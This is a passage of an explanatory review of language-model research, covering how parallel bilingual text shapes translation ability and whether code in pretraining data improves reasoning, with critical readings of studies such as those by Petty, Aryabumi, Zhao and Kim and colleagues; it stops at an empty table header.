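Scores on reasoning and comprehension barely changed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the German score rose from 34.8% to 35.0% and the Spanish score stayed at 38.6%. Some of the other tests are less informative because models this small scored close to chance from the start. On a German test of whether two sentences mean the same, all the models scored about 52%, where guessing gives 50%. In a more relevant test, the models read a passage in one language and had to answer in another. Accuracy fell only from 30.4% to 27.5%, so the models could still connect the two languages.

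The translation errors fit this. Trained without bilingual documents, the English-to-German model wrote German less than half the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, it tended to keep the gist but lose details. For example, it dropped "immediately" from a sentence about students who should receive a grant immediately, and it translated a man's "kids" as his "family".

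Shao and colleagues found the same split inside the models. They took a model's vector for an English sentence and checked whether the nearest of 3,000 foreign sentences was its translation. Halfway through the network, it was 93.7% of the time for the ordinary models and 92.5% for those trained without bilingual documents. For single words, removing the bilingual documents lowered the figure from 68.7% to 55.1%, and in an earlier layer from 40.7% to 19.7%. Separate texts in two languages were apparently enough for a model to match whole sentences by meaning, but not to learn exactly which words correspond.

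### Whether leftover translations explain the remaining 9.8 points

A score of 9.8 is low, but it is not zero, and an imperfect filter is one possible reason. Shao and colleagues had a program estimate the language of each sentence, then calculated how mixed each document was. If a share $p$ of a document is in French and the rest in English, the measure is

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is 0 for a document in one language and highest for an even mix. Documents above 0.1 went to a large language model for a second check, and the rest stayed in the training text. Take a 2,000-word English article with one 20-word French sentence, followed by its translation. Here $p$ is 0.01 and $H$ is about 0.06 (0.08 with base-2 logarithms), so the article stays in. A French phrase inside an English sentence would hardly register at all, because the program judges whole sentences. The filter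 was therefore weakest against the kind of translation that Radford and colleagues found in WebText.

If such passages made up only one token in 10,000, a training set of 120 billion tokens would contain 12 million tokens of them, several times as much as all the French in WebText. Briakou and colleagues' search had a similar limitation, since it missed translations shorter than a sentence.

The 9.8 points could also have other sources. The prompts contained five translated sentences, English shares many words with the three other languages, and BLEU gives credit for names and numbers that stay the same. The matching of whole sentences also stayed nearly intact, which suggests that the models had learned a real correspondence between the languages from separate texts, though leftover translations could have helped there too. If progressively stricter filters kept lowering the score towards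 zero, leftover translations would be the likely source. Shao and colleagues used only one threshold, so translations that the filter missed could still explain part of the score, perhaps a large part.

### Evidence for a shared representation

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, September 2026) supports a different emphasis. On this hypothesis, a language model translates mostly with the machinery it uses for ordinary text: it reads a sentence into an interlingua, an internal representation of meaning shared between languages, then writes from that representation in another language.

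If so, a model's skill at translating from language $S$ to language $T$ should depend on how well it handles each of them, with little that is special to the pair. Brinton and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. They fitted the equation

$$t_{ST} = \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_0$$

where $t_{ST}$ is the BLEU score for the pair, $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's scores on a general knowledge test in each language, and the $\beta$ values are constants chosen for the best fit. This accounted for 73.9% of the variation in Llama's translation scores and 51.0% in Aya's. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages raised Llama's figure to only 74.1% and left Aya's unchanged. The result is awkward for the view that models learn each pair from its own examples, since web pages that translate Turkish into Hindi must be rare. It is less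 telling for pairs with English, because languages with more text also have more English translations, as Briakou and colleagues found.

Brinton and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that matter most for translation in each model. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Most of the important heads were the same for all 56 translation directions tested among eight languages. Disabling the top ten lowered translation scores about twice as much as disabling random nearby heads, and it also hurt performance on the knowledge test within a single language. On a grammar test, it did no more damage than disabling random heads, so translation overlaps only partly with ordinary language use.

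Their third experiment concerns Xhosa, a South African language with little text online. They fine-tuned models either on Xhosa-English translations or on separate texts, 80% of them in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. These are the BLEU scores:

| Model and direction | Before | Separate texts | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
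| TinyAya-3B, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya-3B, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

In translation into English, Llama gained 99% as much from separate texts as from translations, and TinyAya gained 73% as much. The 99% figure needs some caution because fine-tuning Llama on German instead of Xhosa also raised its Xhosa-to-English score, to 19.13, so more than a quarter of the gain may have nothing to do with learning Xhosa. The comparison also favours the separate texts, because only they included extra English, French and German to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. Llama's French-to-English score fell by more than 4 points after fine-tuning on translations, but by only 1 after separate texts. In translation into Xhosa, every score stayed below 5, and Llama gained much more from translations than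 from separate texts.

These models could translate before the experiment began. Brinton and colleagues say that their claims concern fully trained models, and that the shared representation may need parallel text to form. Their results therefore don't conflict with the ablations, which concern how a model learns to translate.

### Imitation and general structure

A text predictor may translate by imitating translations it has read. Or it may learn a general structure of meaning from text in several languages, so that those translations only bring out an ability it almost has already.

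Imitation alone can't account for the results. Models trained without bilingual documents still matched sentences across languages and conveyed the gist, and Llama improved at translating Xhosa after training on mostly monolingual Xhosa text. It would also be strange for 0.3% of the text to restore nearly all of the lost translation ability if the models had no existing ability to build on.

But the translations did more than unlock an existing ability, at least in small models. If they only showed a model what task to perform, five examples in the prompt should work as well. Shao and colleagues' models had five examples and still scored less than half as much without bilingual documents, and Briakou and colleagues' smaller model still lost 5.9 points. The native labels for PaLM did only unlock an ability, since their benefit disappeared once the prompt contained examples. Parallel text in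 training also teaches which words correspond. Brinton and colleagues mention a related case, in which a model learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book in its prompt. Later researchers found that most of the benefit came from the book's example translations, not its explanations.

With 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2 is close in size to the models that depended most on parallel text, and it had very little French to learn a general structure from. The model that Qorib and colleagues trained without added translation pairs was trained on dozens of times as much Indonesian, by their count, as GPT-2 had French. It scored about 1 BLEU from Indonesian into English, while GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French. The tests differ, and French has far more words in common with English. Still, GPT-2 most plausibly learned French mainly from passages with French and English side by side, with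 some help from the similarity of the two languages. Testing this directly would require removing those passages from WebText and retraining GPT-2.

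## Whether training on code improves reasoning outside programming

OpenAI built Codex, a 2021 language model, to write programs from descriptions in English, and trained it on source code for that purpose. A year later, it turned out to be useful for a task that had nothing to do with programming. Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, wanted models to read a sentence and produce a graph, such as a set of events with arrows showing their order. Earlier systems had flattened these graphs into lists of points and arrows. Madaan and colleagues wrote them as code, roughly like this (the example is invented):

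```
class BakeCake:
    steps = ["mix the batter", "heat the oven", "bake"]
    before = [("mix the batter", "bake"), ("heat the oven", "bake")]
```

On three tasks of this kind, Codex did better than GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt, and better than Google's T5 language model fine-tuned on the task. But Madaan and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the flattened lists, which look very different from the text that language models learn from. Codex may therefore have been better at writing structured answers without knowing more about, for example, the order of steps in baking.

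Fu, Peng and Khot made a broader claim in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a blog post finished on 11 December 2022 in which they tried to trace each skill of the GPT-3 models to a step in their training. OpenAI's 002 series was better than its 001 series at chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They conjectured that training on code was at least partly responsible. On 19 December, Liang (2022) announced this in the newsletter *Last Week in AI #198* as "Language models learn to reason from code", although the item itself called the explanations theories.

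Meanwhile, developers were training models on more code. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Better programming alone could justify the increase, but the paper also describes an "anecdotal consensus" among practitioners that code matters for general performance.

### Why released models can't settle the question

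Yang's *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, a set of slides based mostly on Fu's post, lists three changes OpenAI made between the early and late GPT-3 models: training on code, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on instructions paired with good responses, and the reinforcement learning then steers it towards answers that people prefer. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* adds that code-davinci-002, an early member of the later series, was probably not built on the original GPT-3. If so, the amount and quality of its ordinary training text may have changed too. A higher score on a reasoning test doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed.

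The effects of instruction tuning are especially hard to separate from improvements in reasoning because most reasoning tests are written as instructions. A model that gets better at recognising what it is being asked to do will score higher even if it reasons no better.

Studies of released models have also produced conflicting results. In work reviewed by Petty and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that code training improved entity tracking (keeping track of what happens to the things mentioned in a text), while Coda-Forno and colleagues found no benefit on tasks adapted from cognitive psychology. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of code more directly by removing it from a training set and retraining. Question answering got worse in several subjects, but they had not kept the amount of data constant.

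### Adding Python to a Chinese language model

Ma, Liu and colleagues also trained a model of their own, for *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* Their starting point was PanGu, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion weights that another team had trained on 100 gigabytes of text. They built a counterpart, CodePanGu, from scratch with a similar 100 gigabytes of text and about 50 gigabytes of Python. They also tested a larger PanGu that had no code. These are the percentages of correct answers on the four tests unrelated to programming:

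| Test | PanGu, 2.6 billion weights | PanGu, 13 billion | CodePanGu, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| Science | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 |
| Analogies | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 |

CodePanGu beat the PanGu of its own size on all four tests and the larger PanGu on three. Some of the gains were tiny. All the logic scores in the paper are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the logic test had 22 questions and that CodePanGu got one more right. Its gain in science was 0.13 points.

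In a further test, Ma and colleagues put written-out reasoning steps into the prompt and concluded that CodePanGu made better use of them. Their results give this little support. On analogies, the steps raised PanGu's score by 37.3 points and CodePanGu's by 36.7, and on science they raised the scores by 22.8 and 24.2. Because the prompt supplied the steps, the test also couldn't show whether training on code helps a model produce them, as Fu had conjectured.

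Other skills declined. On DuReader, a test of finding answers in a passage, the F1 score fell from 15.29 to 8.73. On two tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.6 points. The paper's summary that code helps "almost without negative transfer" understates these declines.

Code may not be responsible for the gains or the losses, because the two models differed in other ways. CodePanGu trained on 58% more tokens than PanGu. PanGu was an already released model, and Ma and colleagues gathered new text for CodePanGu, imitating PanGu's sources. They also used a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens, compared with PanGu's 40,000. Petty and colleagues point out that the models also differed in their number of attention heads and their training settings.

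### Replacing text with code

Aryabumi and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, kept the total amount of data fixed, so that code replaced text. They trained 64 models, with either 470 million or 2.8 billion weights, and first released the results in August 2024. Their main comparison at the smaller size used 400 billion tokens per model:

| Training | Text tokens (billions) | Code tokens (billions) | Reasoning | Knowledge |
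|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 |
| Half code throughout | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 |

The reasoning score averages 11 tests, mainly of reading comprehension and common sense. The knowledge score comes from two sets of factual questions. The abstract reports that code improved reasoning by up to 8.2% and knowledge by 4.2%, figures that come from comparing "half code, then mostly text" with text alone. These are relative gains, equivalent to 4.0 points for reasoning and 0.4 points for knowledge.

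The training schedule may explain part of this. Both models that finished on mostly text trained in two phases, while the text-only model trained in one long run. The table includes no model that trained in two phases on text alone. The model whose training data was half code throughout also had a single run, and it gained only 2.8 points in reasoning and lost 1.4 in knowledge.

Aryabumi and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment, training six models in a single phase of 200 billion tokens each and varying only the share of code. With 25% code, the reasoning score was 3.4% higher than with none, again in relative terms, and the knowledge score was 3.4% lower. Reasoning held up until code reached 75% of the data, but by then knowledge had fallen by 31%. A model trained on code alone lost 18.3% in reasoning and 86% in knowledge. The knowledge loss is unsurprising, since programs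 contain few of the facts being tested. The largest reasoning gain in this experiment was less than half the headline figure.

The code models' lead also shrank after the cooldown, a short phase with a larger share of the best data that developers often use to finish training. Every model received the same cooldown of 40 billion tokens, a fifth of them code. The text-only model's reasoning score rose from 49.0 to 54.1, while the model trained on half code and then mostly text reached 54.9, so its lead fell from 4 points to 0.8. It now scored slightly lower than the text-only model on knowledge, 10.9 against 11.1.

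Perhaps a small amount of code at the end works almost as well as a large amount earlier, or perhaps the other material in the cooldown, which included mathematics and instructions, produced most of the improvement. A cooldown without code did not improve reasoning in the model that had already trained on 120 billion tokens of code, which favours the first explanation. The text-only model's reasoning score after a code-free cooldown would be more useful, but the summary of results doesn't include it.

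The closest test of Fu's conjecture is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Adding code to the cooldown raised the best model's score from 2.9 to 4.12, a relative gain of 42%, but the model still failed nearly all the problems. Models with 470 million weights are too weak at such problems to show much about how code affects multi-step reasoning. The models with 2.8 billion weights followed the same pattern on the main tests, but the percentages Aryabumi and colleagues give for them compare the code models with one another, not with a text-only model.

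### Separating the effect of code from the loss of text

When code replaces text, a lower score may come from the missing text. Petty and colleagues therefore ran both of the designs described earlier, the competitive one, in which code displaces language, and the additive one, in which code comes on top, with language-only controls for the extra data. Their language data came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and their code from public repositories on GitHub. In both designs, a mixture with a share $m$ of code contains

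$$N_{\text{code}} = m\,N_{\text{total}}, \qquad N_{\text{language}} = (1-m)\,N_{\text{total}}$$

The share $m$ goes up to 0.9 in the competitive design and 0.5 in the additive one. At half code, the token counts are:

| Model | Language tokens (billions) | Code tokens (billions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Competitive, half code | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Additive, half code | 132 | 132 | 264 |
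| Language-only control | 264 | 0 | 264 |

The models had about 374 million weights. Petty and colleagues trained five on each mixture, using different random seeds to vary the starting weights and other chance elements, so that they wouldn't mistake one lucky run for an effect of code.

The study tested the models in two ways. The first was to fine-tune each model on a task and then test it on new combinations of familiar words and structures. These tasks included COGS, which involves turning sentences into logical formulas; COGS-vf, a version with simpler formulas; and English Passivization, which involves rewriting sentences such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" in the passive. The second used the non-code tasks from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. The models answered these without examples or fine-tuning.

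For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta m$$

The slope $\beta$ is the predicted change from no code to all code, so half of it is the predicted change at half code. The table gives that change in percentage points, calculated from their slopes. The last column shows what happened when they added the same amount of extra language instead, for the tasks where they report it:

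| Task | Competitive | Additive | Extra language instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, new grammatical structures | +7.4 | +8.3 | −2.4 |
| COGS-vf, familiar words in new roles | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| COGS, new grammatical structures | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Three-digit arithmetic | +6.2 | +16.5 | |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6.1 | +19.9 | |
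| English Passivization | −20.8 | −13.2 | −9.7 |
| General knowledge | −4.2 | −4.9 | |
| Shared word roots | −4.7 | −2.5 | |
| Reasoning about fantasy stories | −2.4 | −3.1 | |
| Implicatures | −0.7 | +0.3 | |

### Where code helped

The improvement in semantic parsing (turning sentences into formulas) comes almost entirely from sentences with new grammatical structures in COGS-vf. When code made up half the training data, the fitted lines put the additive models at about 24% accuracy on these sentences, compared with about 15% for the language-only controls. On the original COGS, every model got almost all such sentences wrong. When a familiar word appeared in a new role, code helped about as much as extra English did.

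Petty and colleagues tested whether the models had simply learned to write tidier formulas, since formulas look a bit like code. They counted how many answers had matching parentheses and found that training on code made almost no difference in most cases. They conclude that the models had become better at working out which word plays which role. Matching parentheses are a crude measure of a well-formed formula, but the result makes the simpler explanation less likely.

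In arithmetic, the gains were larger and grew with the number of digits up to a point. In the competitive design, scores peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, so a straight line fits them only loosely. Extra data may partly explain the larger gains in the additive design, since there are no slopes for a language-only control, but it can't explain the gains in the competitive design.

These questions were multiple-choice, which made them easier than calculating the answers from scratch. In one, the task is to multiply 68,824 by 42,716 and choose from seven answers, including "banana" and "house". Ruling out the words raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in seven to one in five, and estimating the number of digits in the product raises it further. The models may have learned some arithmetic from code, or just enough about numbers to rule out bad answers.

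### Where code did harm

The largest loss was on English Passivization, where both the sentence and the answer are ordinary English. The additive models were trained on as much English as the model without code and still did worse. Extra English also lowered the score, which the experiment doesn't explain, so code accounts for only part of the decline. The exact sizes of the declines are also doubtful, because the two fitted lines start at 89% and 78% even though the model without code is the same in both designs. A straight line therefore fits at least one set of scores badly.

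The additive models also did worse on general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, despite being trained on the same amount of English. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of language in the training data matters as well as the amount. Another possibility is that code takes up some of the limited room a model this small has for facts.

The paper also lists implicatures among the tasks that code harmed. This task tests whether a model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, as when someone answers "aren't you afraid?" with "sharks never attack anybody." The evidence for harm is very weak, because scores were around 52%, close to chance, and rose slightly in the additive design.

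The four BigBench tasks in the lower part of the table have a further weakness because Petty and colleagues found them by searching the results for tasks on which models trained on more code scored lower. With so many tasks, some would show a decline by chance.

### Testing the whole collection of tasks

Petty and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the overall pattern could be due to chance. Within each BigBench task, they shuffled the code shares, so that a score from a model with 50% code might be labeled 10%, and refitted the line. Shuffling removes any real link between code and performance, so the shuffled slopes vary only by chance. The researchers then pooled the real and shuffled slopes, divided the pool at random 10,000 times, and counted how often a division produced a difference as large as the real one.

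For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), so code changed performance on some tasks, and by different amounts. The upper quartile, the slope that a quarter of tasks exceed, was also higher than expected by chance (p = 0.006). The average slope and the lower quartile were not significantly different.

Petty and colleagues took five such measurements in each of four conditions, 20 in all. The result for variance would survive a strict correction for that many measurements, but the result for the upper quartile would not. They report broadly similar results in the other conditions, except that in the additive design, the real slopes for tasks with written answers were no more spread out than the shuffled ones.

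The average didn't change significantly, so the test doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that adding code helps on balance. It shows more clearly that the effect of code depends on the task, with somewhat better evidence for gains on the most favourable tasks than for losses on the least favourable ones.

### How this compares with the popular claim

An average over reasoning tests can hide opposite effects. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine training mixtures in which code made up 25, 35 or 45% of the data. In models with 1 billion weights, more code was correlated with lower scores on HellaSwag (−0.94) and on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks (−0.77), but with higher scores on SIQA, a test about social situations (0.51). With nine mixtures, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 could easily be chance, so the losses are better supported than the gain. Aryabumi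 and colleagues' single reasoning score includes both HellaSwag and SIQA among its 11 tests.

Later summaries often omit the tasks on which training on code hurt performance. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper about visual puzzles, cites an ablation that found "positive effects on compositional tasks like semantic parsing and mathematics". This wording closely follows Petty and colleagues' abstract, but the next sentence of the abstract reports harm to language and knowledge tasks.

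In these experiments, code raised scores by a few points on most of the tasks it helped, raised arithmetic scores by more, and lowered scores elsewhere. This is much less than a general improvement in reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues also did not find from standalone programs in 2026. But Fu's conjecture was about models large enough to reason in several written steps, and in the studies by Ma, Aryabumi, Petty and their colleagues, the models with code in their pretraining (the main training, before any fine-tuning) had at most 2.8 billion weights. Petty and colleagues did not test that ability, Ma and colleagues supplied the steps themselves, and Aryabumi and colleagues' small models failed nearly every problem that required it. The conjecture could still be partly right for large models, but these studies provide little evidence for it.

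## Which parts of code data help, and what they cost

Adding code to the training data raises some scores and lowers others, so perhaps only certain features of code are useful for other tasks. A short program shows the main candidates:

```
# Work out how much money is left
money = 20
for price in [4, 7]:
    money = money - price
print(money)
```

The layout follows strict rules, and the indented line belongs to the loop above it. The value of `money` changes from 20 to 16 to 9, and a model must track it to predict the program's output. The lines form a procedure that would also work for other prices. The comment at the top explains the program's purpose in English, as tutorials and forum answers do at greater length. Researchers have tested all of these features, but with different methods and at different stages of training.

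### Removing programs but keeping explanations

Zhao and colleagues sorted their 10-trillion-token corpus into seven domains: web text, code, code-text mixtures, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They then removed the code domain but kept the mixtures. The code domain contained only standalone functions and scripts, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations stripped out. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that alternate between code and prose counted as mixtures.

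Their main models were mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The corpus has 10 trillion tokens, but the models probably trained on a sample of it. The appendix lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a full pass through the corpus would need sequences of about 200,000 tokens, far longer than usual.

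Programming depended heavily on pure code, as expected. On mathematics, the model with code scored 14.38% lower on average than the model without it. The table shows how much higher or lower the model with code scored on each test:

| Test | Relative difference with code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.4% |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
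| MATH (competition problems) | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | −2.11% |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | −2.39% |

Relative differences look large when scores are low. Zhao and colleagues also trained four other models, for which they report absolute scores. In one of them, the Minerva-Math score was 13.6 without code and 9.9 with it, a difference of 27% but only 3.7 points.

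Two of these four models were mixtures with fewer experts, and two were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The first figure in each cell is the score with code and the second is the score without it. The last column averages all the mathematics scores listed for each model, because the paper's own overall figures don't always match them:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | All mathematics |
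|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Dense, 5 billion weights | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

All four models did slightly worse at mathematics with code in their training data, by 3 to 6% on average. The loss was clearest on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But all four did better with code on OlympiadBench, where the main model had done 47% worse. This makes it doubtful that code does the most damage on the hardest problems, though a small average loss seems fairly secure.

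The 5-billion-weight model scored 48.8% when trained with code and 25.0% without it on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Training with code lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and the drop was larger for the smaller dense model. The 1-billion-weight model scored 33.9 with code and 39.5 without, while the larger one scored 52.0 and 53.8.

### What a fixed token budget can show

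Every remaining domain grew in proportion to fill the gap that the code left. If code has a share $c$ of the tokens and another domain has a share $d$, removing the code raises the other domain's share to

$$d' = \frac{d}{1-c}$$

Zhao and colleagues put the usual share of code at roughly 10 to 30%. Suppose it is 20%, and mathematics makes up 10%. Removing the code raises the share of mathematics to 12.5%, so the model trains on a quarter more mathematics. That could matter a lot, since the 32-expert model's score on MATH500 fell from 26.4 to 7.0 when they removed the mathematics data instead of the code. The extra mathematics could plausibly account for the whole improvement from dropping code, and they acknowledge this trade-off.

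The result is useful to a developer with a limited budget, but it doesn't show that code interferes with mathematical reasoning. To test that, researchers could replace the code with web text alone while holding the mathematics constant, or add the code as extra data, as Petty and colleagues did with smaller models.

Including mathematics data involved trade-offs too. It raised scores by 37% on CodeForces, a competitive programming test, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what short programs do, and by 3% on HellaSwag.

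### Mathematics laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains in earlier studies to structured reasoning text, such as code-text mixtures and worked mathematics. They looked for mathematical documents that resemble code and trained on more of them, but never checked their explanation by removing the mixtures.

Zhao and colleagues found these documents by training a simple text classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then running it on their mathematics data. The documents it selected tended to have subgoals, indented steps and checks of the result. They averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in the original MATH collection, and were more than five times as long. The researchers used them to replace part of the other mathematics data, so the total amount stayed the same.

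Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, again in relative terms, with gains of 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench. GSM8K fell by 6% and programming by about 1%. Because no code was added or removed, this comparison avoids the main problem with the code ablation. It shows that some mathematical documents are much more useful than others. But the selected documents were also longer and more detailed, so their code-like layout may just be a sign of a thorough solution. The result also doesn't establish where the gains in other researchers' experiments came from.

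More structured text is not always better, even for mathematics. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 10 billion tokens, varying the split between general mathematical web pages and worked solutions. The loss on GSM8K solutions (lower is better) was 1.785 with web pages alone, 1.608 with 20% worked solutions, and 7.513 with worked solutions alone. The last figure is so high partly because they had only 277 million tokens of solutions, which they repeated about 36 times to train that model. But the loss was already rising at 30% worked solutions.

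### Changing the structure and wording of code

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer 120,000 programming instructions in ten programming languages. They then made copies of this dataset, each with one feature of the code altered, and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. The 3,331 fine-tuning runs covered models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

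They first compared four options: no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on code, fine-tuning on ordinary language, and fine-tuning on an equal mix of the two. Code or the mix came out best on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks and on 64% of the natural-language tasks. One of these two options would come out best about half the time by chance, so the evidence for a benefit in natural language is modest.

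Nearly every alteration lowered scores compared with the original code. Changes to structure generally did more harm than changes to names, keywords or comments, especially on mathematics and programming tasks. Here is how the main alterations would look for the line `money = money - price`:

| Alteration | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | `money=money-price` | Belongs to the more harmful group, structural changes |
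| Rename variables | `var_1 = var_1 - var_2` | Belongs to the less harmful group, changes to wording |
| Remove, shuffle or falsify comments | "Queue for the oven" | Belongs to the less harmful group, changes to wording |
| Pseudocode | SUBTRACT price FROM money | Often as good as code or better, except for writing programs |
| Flowchart | [Subtract price] → [Next price] | Often as good as code or better, except for writing programs |
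| Numbered steps in plain English | "3. Subtract the price from the money." | Generally the worst |

Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, even though Waheed and colleagues count them as structural changes. The results therefore don't fit a simple rule that structure matters and wording doesn't. Both formats keep the program's order and branching but drop its exact syntax. Plain English steps also keep the order, but they express the branching in sentences. A visible outline of the procedure thus seems to help more than either exact syntax or a description in prose. Removing every space is a less precise test because it also runs words together.

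Surprisingly, models fine-tuned on code with misleading comments, or with nonsense words in place of keywords, often performed similarly to those fine-tuned on the original code. The programming language made a small difference. Python was often best for natural-language tasks, while Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

These findings all concern fine-tuning. The models had already learned to read code, so they might handle damaged code that a model being trained on code for the first time could not.

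### Keeping track of changing values

Earlier work found better evidence that code data helps with one skill, keeping track of objects as they change. A program's variables change as it runs, and predicting the next line often requires knowing their current values. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether practice with variables carries over to stories about objects. A model read which items were in each of seven boxes, then up to 12 changes, such as "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and had to state what each box contained.

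Kim and colleagues compared ordinary models from three families with versions trained on additional code. They reported results separately by how many changes had affected a box, because a model can copy the contents of an unchanged box from the opening description. On boxes that had changed, code training clearly helped the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights and the DeepSeek model with 7 billion. The gains were small for Google's Gemma model with 8 billion weights and for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion, neither version of which did better than random guessing on these boxes.

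The extra training, rather than the code, might explain the gains. Kim and colleagues also tested models with additional mathematics training, which helped very little. For example, Code Llama with 34 billion weights got 45.5% of the changed boxes right, and a version with further mathematics training got 47.9%. This makes it less likely that any kind of extra training would produce the gains, but the comparison is imperfect because the mathematics datasets were often far smaller and the models with the most mathematics training had already trained on code.

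The result fits the idea that models learn to track things from variables in code, since the boxes task is close to running a simple program. It doesn't show that the same training would improve a model's legal arguments, for example. The result suggests that the benefit depends on the size of the model and the amount of code. DeepSeek's code model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens of additional data and Code Llama on 500 billion.

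### Procedures in the training text

Code might also help by showing how to solve a type of problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they estimated each document's effect with an influence function:

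$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer to a question, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the training loss on document $x$. The gradients ($\nabla$) measure how each quantity changes with the model's weights, and $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. The formula estimates how much the answer's log-probability would change if document $x$ had counted for more in training. A positive value means the document made the answer more likely.

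For each of two models, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The mathematics questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving linear equations. The answer to a factual question appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but the answer to a mathematics question almost never did. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions too, even though the numbers were different. Some of the most influential documents contained a formula or code for calculating a slope.

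The models had apparently learned procedures they could apply to new numbers, instead of looking up memorised answers. But these procedures were for the same kind of problem, so the documents about slopes didn't have to help with anything else. Code was also strongly over-represented both among the documents that made correct reasoning most likely and among those that made it least likely. Code therefore mattered for these questions, but its overall effect may not have been good.

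*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports similarly specific benefits from pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms, with no human explanations. Structure alone can therefore be useful, but different kinds of sequences improved different algorithmic skills.

### Fine-tuning on worked programming solutions

A program usually shows only the finished solution. Recent developers also fine-tune models on long written solutions that include false starts, checks and corrections. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied this kind of training (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). Most of their experiments used mathematics, but in one they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 worked solutions to programming problems. They tested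 it at several points along the way:

| Training steps | MATH500 | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Programming | Average length of MATH500 answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
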